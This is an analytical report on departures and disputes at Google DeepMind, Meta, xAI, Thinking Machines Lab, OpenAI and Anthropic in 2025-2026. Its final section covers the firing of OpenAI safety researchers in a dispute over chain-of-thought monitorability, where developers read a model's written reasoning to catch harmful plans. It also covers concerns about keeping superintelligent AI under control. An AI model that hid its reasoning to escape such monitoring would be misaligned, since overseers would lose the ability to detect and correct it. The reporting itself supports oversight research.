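Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told DeepMind staff at a meeting on 6 August that daily work would stay the same. Employees also learned there that some teams would move from DeepMind into the main company. According to Asianet Newsable's *Google's Sergey Brin Has Reportedly Urged AI Talent To Go All In*, which summarizes the Reuters report, these teams were non-technical, and senior leaders expected the simpler structure to reduce friction over TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Kavukcuoglu remains chief AI architect and helps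 settle disputes over the chips.

Google released four new Gemini models that autumn and returned to the top of industry benchmarks alongside its rivals. "Being at the frontier is priority zero and Google is executing," Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). موريس's Arabic version of the interview, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, reports that morale also rose. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that DeepMind was no longer a leading lab. Gemini researchers hung the report at their desks for motivation and demanded a retraction once they had returned to the top.

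The investments behind this recovery seem to predate the August changes. Kavukcuoglu said in November that DeepMind had chosen the right investments six or seven months earlier, which would have been in April or May, when Hassabis was still chief executive. The departures don't seem to have stopped those investments from succeeding.

### A feud, a change of purpose or ordinary turnover?

A feud between the two merged groups doesn't explain the departures, because scientists left from both. Dean, Ghemawat and Le came from Brain, Jumper and Silver came from DeepMind, and Vinyals had worked in both. Kavukcuoglu, who ended up in the strongest position, had been at DeepMind since 2012.

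A conflict between Google's headquarters and the London lab is more plausible. The two had disagreed for years about how independent DeepMind should be. Reuters had earlier found that Hassabis worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. One source told Reuters that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu. Still, nobody has reported that a group of DeepMind's leaders acted together to resist the change, and Hassabis publicly endorsed his successor. The London union is the closest thing to a faction, because its members have acted together for months over what their work is for. But Dean and his co-founders didn't give military contracts as a reason.

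Ordinary turnover probably explains some of the departures. Dean had spent 27 years at Google and may have wanted to try something else. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that such moves are very common in AI and that DeepMind's strategy hadn't changed. But long service can't explain Shazeer's exit, which came less than two years after he returned. So many leaders of one project leaving at once is also unusual. Of the four Gemini leaders in the interview about its origins, only Kavukcuoglu was still at DeepMind by the end of that summer.

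DeepMind's change from a research lab to a product division explains more of the evidence. It explains why the lab restricted publication, broke up a prize-winning team, and shifted responsibility towards the executive who was putting Gemini into Google's products. It also meant that longer-serving staff no longer worked in the kind of organisation they had joined.

That explanation seems incomplete, because it would lead one to expect DeepMind to lose mainly people outside Gemini's field. Zeki found that specialists in that field, which covers language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and only 15.6% of those who joined, while DeepMind gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science. Nolan calls the loss of specialists in Gemini's field a net loss, but the percentages are shares of leavers and joiners,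 not headcounts. In the third quarter, DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. At that rate, it would have hired about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost.

These are the specialists rivals most want to hire, so competition seems a likelier cause of their departures than disappointed scientific ideals. Rapid growth is a less likely cause, because DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year from 2022, far more slowly than OpenAI's. The change of purpose probably mattered most to long-serving scientists, but it was also a response to competition, because Google merged the two groups to catch up with OpenAI.

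## Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab: teams assembled quickly

Google DeepMind began with two research groups that were each about a decade old. Meta's superintelligence group, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab instead each hired a leading team within months, mostly from competitors, and each soon lost some of the team's key members.

### Meta starts again after Llama 4

Meta had been doing AI research since 2013, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, founded the lab now called FAIR. A separate group built Llama, a family of language models that anyone could download. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. Meta had advertised a high rank on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but it had entered a different version tuned for conversation. LMArena's operators objected, and the downloadable version ranked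 much lower. Meta denied training the model on test questions. It postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was unhappy with Llama's progress. That same month he sent a WhatsApp message to Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, which prepared training data for other companies. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent him a memo explaining what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026), which draws on a podcast interview with both men, reports that Wang recommended a small team of exceptional people with the means to rebuild the work.

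In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Wang stopped running Scale, kept his seat on its board and took charge of Meta's new lab. He had never led the training of a frontier model, but Zuckerberg chose him partly because he thought Wang could recruit people who had.

### The pay offers of 2025

Zuckerberg and Wang spent that summer hiring. Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered OpenAI's best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million and even larger pay packages, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. Altman was trying to keep those people, so he had some reason to make Meta look desperate. Anthropic refused to match these offers.

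The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who had worked at Meta for 11 years. The Wall Street Journal put its value at up to $1.5 billion if he earned the highest bonuses and Meta's shares did very well. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the newspaper's description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch refused the package, then joined Meta a few months later for pay that neither side disclosed, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

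Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report that Google and Meta also gave AI researchers large stock packages that vested unusually fast. Some recipients could sell their shares within months. Fast vesting makes an offer more attractive, but it also gives staff less reason to stay, because they have fewer unvested shares to lose by leaving.

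### New staff above old staff

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg brought Meta's AI work together as Meta Superintelligence Labs. In August Wang divided it into four groups. TBD Lab, which he led, trained the large new models. FAIR continued longer-term research under Rob Fergus. A third group, under former GitHub head Nat Friedman, handled products and applied research, and a fourth ran the infrastructure.

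Most of the famous recruits went to TBD Lab. According to Fortune, as cited by Exame, the core group behind the models has fewer than 200 people and is closer to 100. It depends on a far larger engineering organisation and on capital spending that Meta expects to reach $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. A group that small can make its own decisions quickly, but it has to agree with the rest of Meta on data, chips and products. On those matters, the newcomers disagreed with people who had been at the company much longer.

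The New York Times reported in December 2025 that Wang had disagreed with Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, about his team's priorities. Cox and Bosworth wanted the team to train its models on Instagram and Facebook data and improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Both positions make sense for a company that earns nearly all its money from advertising and is behind in AI, so the dispute could have arisen without a clash of personalities.

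Meta had already cut about 600 jobs in the superintelligence organisation on 22 October. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, which kept hiring. Wang told staff in a memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". That is a reasonable argument about coordination, and Llama 4, which the old structure had just produced, gave it some support. But he applied it to the groups where most of Meta's longer-serving AI staff worked and exempted the one he had built, which could suggest to the remaining FAIR staff that TBD Lab mattered more.

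LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to found a start-up. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to work on "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. The reorganisation had also put him under Wang. In an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026, he called Wang inexperienced in research but a fast learner. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he said. He also said that the team had "fudged" Llama 4's results a little and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. By then LeCun was promoting a start-up based on the opposite technical approach, but his scientific disagreement with Meta began many years before he founded it. He had stayed despite that disagreement while Meta left FAIR largely alone.

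### Recruits who left, and what the lab shipped

Some new recruits left even sooner than the old staff. Wired reported in August 2025 that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month at the new lab. A year later, Axios wrote that several prized recruits had left quickly, some for OpenAI.

Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving too, less than a year after he arrived. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant. His reason is unknown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company*, and Meta declined to comment. He stayed to finish the work, which does not fit well with the idea that Meta's recruits were mercenaries who left when it suited them. His case also shows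 that a departure date can mislead, because a researcher may decide to leave long before resigning, and the company may lose very little if the project is already complete.

In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested AI systems for security weaknesses. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* reports that two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to work under Friedman, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, under Fergus at FAIR. About four months later all three had left, along with other members of the team. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes Stone, who told Semafor that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned." He attributed the break to different approaches to work and said the lab was still committed to AI safety.

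The Virtue AI team had already worked together, which is usually the attraction of hiring a whole start-up. But its members were new to Meta, and its founders reported into two different parts of the organisation. A close-knit group may adapt to a new employer less easily than the same people hired individually, because its members already agree on how to work. Meta hasn't said what the differences were, so this explanation is a guess.

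Despite all this, the rebuilt lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after Wang arrived. 凤凰网科技, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by September Meta had released several competitive models and a very cheap coding agent. The day before Tulloch's announcement, Meta launched an agent that can send emails and shop online for its users. The departures evidently didn't stop Wang's group from replacing Llama, which Zuckerberg had hired him to do.

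### xAI loses all eleven co-founders

Musk started xAI in March 2023 with eleven co-founders, whom he recruited from OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Tesla. Eight were still there at the end of 2025, and all eight left in the first three months of 2026. Most of the dates below come from Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026) and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

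| Co-founder | Work at xAI | Left | Reported reason or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Engineering infrastructure | April 2024 | Returned to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Research | February 2025 | Joined Morph Labs, later founded Math Inc. |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | July 2025 | Started an investment firm |
| Greg Yang | Research | January 2026 | Lyme disease; still advises informally |
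| Tony Wu | Reasoning team | 9 or 10 February 2026 | Said it was time for his next chapter |
| Jimmy Ba | AI safety | 10 February 2026 | Reported tension over model performance |
| Toby Pohlen | Macrohard project | By mid-March 2026 | None reported |
| Zihang Dai | Research | By mid-March 2026 | None reported |
| Guodong Zhang | Image generation | 12 March 2026 | None reported |
| Manuel Kroiss | Pretraining | March 2026 | None reported |
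| Ross Nordeen | Operations, close to Musk | 27 March 2026 | None reported |

In March 2025 xAI merged with Musk's social network X, in a deal that valued the combined company at $113 billion. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with SpaceX shares, at a valuation of $250 billion. Wu and Ba resigned about a week later.

Musk gave two different explanations for the exits. In February he suggested that xAI had outgrown its founders. He wrote on 11 February that a fast-growing company has to change its structure and that this had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", and he said at a staff meeting that month that some people suit the early stage of a venture better than the later ones. But on 12 March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another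 Co-Founder Departs* (2026). His 11 February statement implies that he pushed some people out, although Wu's and Ba's public farewells were friendly and read like ordinary resignations.

The rebuild immediately disrupted Macrohard, xAI's attempt to build an agent that could do any office job. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reports that xAI put the project on hold when Pohlen left, only weeks after he had taken it over. About a dozen senior engineers had also left.

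### Musk's control

Power at xAI seems to have rested with Musk and a few people close to him. According to The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*, Nordeen, whom Business Insider called Musk's "right-hand operator", reported directly to him. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some departing executives had clashed with two of Musk's advisers, Jared Birchall and John Hering, over xAI's management and finances. Mike Liberatore left after three months as chief financial officer and later joined OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the general counsel and the head of product engineering left within the same year.

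In a related complaint, Tesla shareholders allege in court that Musk in effect directed their money into his own private company when Tesla, which he also runs, invested $2 billion in xAI in January 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former engineer sued xAI in June, alleging that it illegally fired him after he raised safety concerns. If his allegation is true, using voice at xAI led to his exit.

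The Next Web argues that Musk's management style works well in hardware, where he built SpaceX and Tesla, and badly in research, where the best people have many alternatives. This is plausible, but the article gives no testimony from the founders, and most of them put up with that style for almost three years. Vahid Kazemi, who worked on xAI's audio models, complained to NBC News that he had regularly worked 12-hour days, including weekends and holidays. But he also wrote that "all A.I. labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring", which is a criticism of the whole industry.

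Concentrated control has some advantages. Nobody at xAI could hold up Musk's decisions for months, and the company built Colossus, a computing cluster with more than 200,000 advanced chips. He also replaced people quickly. He hired two leaders from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, and went back through xAI's rejected job applications, apologising to the applicants. Then SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion, about twice its valuation nine months earlier. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on five unnamed insiders, that Musk told Cursor's staff in August that xAI had "fallen behind".

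Three years after recruiting one founding team, Musk was trying to catch up by buying another. The reorganisations continued. In November 2026 his AI group, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Zhang, the co-founder who had overseen image generation, had left eight months earlier.

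### The break at Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, largely with people she knew from OpenAI. In July it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion, then the largest first funding round in Silicon Valley's history. In October it released its first product, Tinker, which lets developers adapt an existing model to a particular task. By the end of the year Tulloch had left for Meta, but Murati was reportedly discussing a new funding round at a valuation of $50 billion.

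On 14 January 2026, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of products, announced that three more leading researchers were returning to OpenAI from the start-up: Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer and a co-founder; Luke Metz, another co-founder; and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Kahn and Goldman report that at least two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving by the next day.

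Murati told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to the technology publication Core Memory. A source told Wired that Zoph had passed confidential information to competitors, as The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* reports. But Simo wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Zoph, OpenAI and Thinking Machines gave Fortune no on-the-record comment.

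The accounts partly overlap. Simo said the hiring had been under way for several weeks, so Murati's chief technology officer was in talks with a competitor for some time before he told her. Murati could have considered that alone unethical. The allegation about confidential information is much more serious, but it rests on one unnamed source. Simo's memo defended a senior hire on the day she announced him, so it is not independent evidence that he did nothing wrong.

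The reasons for the group's exit are also disputed. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering people "insane packages" to return. The same person mentioned frustration over unclear product plans but said the start-up had recently dealt with the problem. Zoph's new job at OpenAI is some evidence that product plans mattered. He reported to Simo rather than to the head of research, and Metz and Schoenholz reported to him, so the three may have wanted to build products. IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026) attributes Zoph's exit to a disagreement with Murati but doesn't say what it was about.

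The former researcher also suspected that Simo wanted to damage the start-up's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing a founding team break up. If so, OpenAI had a reason to pay the three more than their work alone would justify, which would help explain the size of their packages. Nobody has produced direct evidence of that motive.

### After January

Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left in July 2026, the fourth to do so within a year. She said that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Within days, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to do research on recursive self-improvement. That move is consistent with her stated reasons, because a researcher at a large lab doesn't have to raise money or run a company.

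Business Insider reported that Meta had hired five members of the founding team, including Tulloch and Joshua Gross, who had helped to build Tinker. Murati's new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, came from Meta, where he had created PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models. NDTV Profit reports that the start-up had grown to around 130 people by the time Gross left, more than four times its size at launch.

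Thinking Machines also kept producing models. In November 2026 it released Inkling 2 Small, the first of its second generation, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The company reported a score of 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The leading models were scoring in the fifties that autumn, so Thinking Machines was well behind the companies that had hired its founders.

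Two of the three who returned to OpenAI soon left again. *Barret Zoph se va otra vez de OpenAI* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that Zoph had been in charge of selling AI to businesses, and that OpenAI confirmed in June, without giving a reason, that he was leaving after five months. His boss, Simo, had been on medical leave since April, which may have made Zoph's position harder. In August Zoph became a vice-president of research at Google, where he works on Gemini. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz joined Meta's superintelligence group the same month. He arrived about two weeks before Tulloch, his fellow co-founder, announced that he was leaving the group.

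### Offers, authority or the lack of a shared past

Offers from richer rivals explain much of the turnover at Thinking Machines. A start-up with $2 billion can't outbid Meta and OpenAI for many people at once, and its shares are far from a public listing. Kahn and Goldman add that such companies may also struggle to get enough chips. But a funding round at $50 billion would have roughly quadrupled the company's valuation, so a co-founder who expected the round to succeed had a strong financial reason to wait a few months. Zoph and Metz evidently either didn't think it was worth waiting for or had fallen out with Murati badly enough not to care. The quarrel probably determined when and how Zoph left, while OpenAI's money made it easy for others to follow.

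Outside offers explain much less about the departures from xAI. Meta was reportedly offering top researchers up to $300 million over four years, but of the xAI founders whose next jobs are known, only Kosic went to a large competitor. A lack of resources doesn't seem to explain the departures either, since xAI had plenty of chips and capital. Eight founders left in the three months when Musk merged the company into SpaceX, reorganised it and declared that it had been built wrongly. This timing best fits a conflict over direction and authority.

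The timing also has a less dramatic possible explanation. The merger turned the founders' xAI stock into shares of a company that was about to go public. SpaceX listed in June, and the listing made more than 4,400 current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026). Founders whose shares had vested no longer needed to stay to become rich, so they may have been unhappy for a long time and left when they could afford to.

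Meta's pay offers explain why people joined but explain little about why they left. LeCun said he left over scientific direction and who gave him orders. Meta attributed the Virtue AI break to different ways of working, which is close to what one would expect from people with no shared past. Tulloch doesn't clearly fit any of the three explanations, since he had spent more than a decade at Meta and gave no public reason.

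The lack of a shared past doesn't seem to explain all of these problems. Most of Murati's founding group at Thinking Machines Lab had worked together at OpenAI, as Anthropic's founders had, but the group began to break up within a year. Musk's co-founders at xAI came from five employers, and most of them stayed for nearly three years. Having taken the same side in a serious dispute, as Anthropic's founders did before they left OpenAI, may matter more than having been colleagues.

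Old ties may also pull people out of a new team. Kosic, Verma, Knight, Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and reportedly Weng all went back to OpenAI. Tulloch and Gross went back to Meta, and Zoph later went back to Google, where he had started in 2016. Some of this is unavoidable, because the field has so few large employers that an experienced researcher has probably worked for several of them. But former colleagues are also effective recruiters, because they know what a person is good at and what he or she disliked about the last job. The people they win back don't always stay. Zoph's second spell at OpenAI lasted five months, and Metz's about seven.

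## Researchers against management at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Most of the people who fell out with a developer in the earlier cases did so over their own job, their boss or their share of the chips. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly objected to how fast both companies were building more powerful AI, which was a broader complaint. Their protest is better treated as one case than two because they signed the same petition and repeated each other's warnings, and some had worked at both companies.

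### From resignations to a petition

Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote in a farewell letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He didn't say why he was leaving and referred to Anthropic only vaguely. The company told CNN that it was grateful for his work but that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards.

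Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI, announced her exit in a New York Times essay about the company's advertising plans. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and she feared that the company could end up manipulating them.

That week the Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee and said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI dropped the adult mode later that year, though not necessarily for her reasons.

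In the summer, hundreds of staff at several developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic had responded to Sharma's resignation by playing down Sharma's role, which is harder for a company to do with so many people. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said the petition asked the US government to pace AI development. The Wall Street Journal described it as a call for an international effort to slow development so that safety research could keep up.

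*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the petition had 1,386 signers when Wang posted about it, and that she guessed this was 8–10% of everyone working at frontier developers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, puts the number of OpenAI signers at 394. If Wang's guess is right, about nine in ten employees did not sign. But those who train and test models are harder to replace than those who sell them, and they probably signed at a higher rate.

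Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed letters at pivotal moments in their companies' relationships with the government. After Anthropic clashed with senior officials earlier in the year, researchers made it harder for the company to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Google kept its Pentagon contract despite a letter from employees opposing it.

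### Coxon resigns and his colleagues agree with him

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in a series of posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He wanted American developers to agree to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

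The posts reached at least 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The three years that its headline attributes to Anthropic cover Coxon's time at both companies. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, he told Axios in an interview summarised in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Staff there must stay six months before any shares vest, so he left with none and had nothing to gain from the company's valuation.

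Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that it would start cutting corners as the pressure to win increased. His posts are therefore better read as a prediction about how competition affects a company than as a report of misconduct.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its safety methods, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger called Coxon correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. But he also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" and that the risk from current models was low, so he shared Coxon's view of the danger without endorsing the charge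 of irresponsibility. According to Curi, several other Anthropic employees backed Coxon's concerns.

Within days, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the same estimate as Hubinger. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Both posts appear in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

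Dario Amodei and Sam Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

### How much the researchers changed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry. Some researchers criticised the group openly, and Brockman cancelled the donation. OpenAI also changed its position on state laws. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits of AI developers. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

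OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that what "ultimately drives our policy positions" is what the company sees in its own technology and how fast its capabilities are advancing. Other sources close to the developers said executives had also responded to a political backlash and to scrutiny of safety incidents. Once executives expected some regulation anyway, it made sense to influence the rules instead of simply fighting them. Public opinion had also become a problem for the industry. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* cited an AP-NORC poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans said AI was developing too quickly.

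All of these pressures increased in the same few months, so the timing doesn't show which mattered most. Altman's September pledge could have been a response to Coxon, to the public reaction to the Hugging Face attack or to Anthropic, which had just made the same promise. The donation is better evidence of the researchers' influence, because they had criticised that particular group and the decision was Brockman's own, although he may have had other reasons.

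People who campaign for a change tend to take credit for it, and executives prefer to say that they followed the evidence, not that their staff pressured them. An OpenAI investor, who had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top talent. If managers believe this, researchers can influence policy without threatening to resign, because managers will consider how researchers might react before deciding.

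One source close to the Trump administration disliked the result, saying that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Officials who negotiate with a developer want to know that its position will last, and they have less reason to think so if its own scientists might overturn a deal.

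### The dismissals of 1 October

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had fired Wang, Korbak and Balesni, all of whom had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in the previous month.

Their dispute with the company concerned how much of a model's reasoning people can see. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read these steps to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. In a 2025 paper, lead authors Balesni and Korbak and their co-authors, including Wang, argued for preserving this "monitorability". A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable but would be harder to supervise.

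Most of what outsiders know about the investigation comes from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such opaque models. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt the text.

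Meanwhile, Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. OpenAI's managers disagreed with Korbak about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access.

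On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but the company started a leak investigation. Its security staff asked Wang, Korbak and Balesni to unlock their personal phones. Investigators told Balesni they suspected Greenblatt was the leaker. They found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on the encrypted app Signal. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Greenblatt and the three deny leaking anything confidential to The Information.

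In its first statement, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The table compares the reasons the three say they were given with their answers and OpenAI's later comments. It draws on The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Hindustan Times and the open letter.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment to the Journal |
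|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but his use of it was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The same |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had asked the IT staff to end her access, opened one email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

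OpenAI's comments rule out some of the simplest explanations for the firings but don't offer another. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct but did not connect the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. A week earlier, OpenAI had said that the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times.

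The three published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and Mission Advisory Council on 8 October. They argued that the company had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, so Korbak could only follow them as they stood at the time. They asked OpenAI to bring in the outside auditors it had promised, keep its models monitorable, and state clearly how employees may work with safety organisations. They were especially worried that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

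OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the text in Financial Express. It didn't describe the breach, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private. It also said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, that it would remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and that it agreed the industry needed to preserve monitorability.

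Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or whether the company told the three about the additional breach. The three say they got no written explanation. They also mention rumours that somebody had shared a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised this with them. An employer can have good legal reasons to withhold such details, but it would also withhold them if its case were weak.

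Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for his warnings about monitorability. Balesni seems less sure. After the Journal's article, he wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI would hardly have needed an investigation to punish people simply for signing the petition, since hundreds of its staff had signed. But the three had also worked with outsiders on subjects the company considered commercially sensitive.

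OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Critics see a pattern in these cases. The pattern is suggestive, but researchers who care most about safety also tend to talk most to outside experts, so an employer that strictly enforced its confidentiality rules would fire more of them even if it didn't object to their views.

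### What OpenAI did next

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals, which they called the firing of apparent whistleblowers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they wanted a promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, employees were able to raise a specific concern with executives, but it failed to change the testing because of the release schedule.

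In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general accused the company of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company announced agreements under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models or safeguards from the inside. METR got access to records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

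But the access was much narrower than an employee's. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that these were short pilots, none of which would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices. The assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's staff could discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI had approved. All three dismissed researchers said that Altman had retreated from his September pledge. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he asked colleagues why the company was still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised so much more, and that nobody had a good answer.

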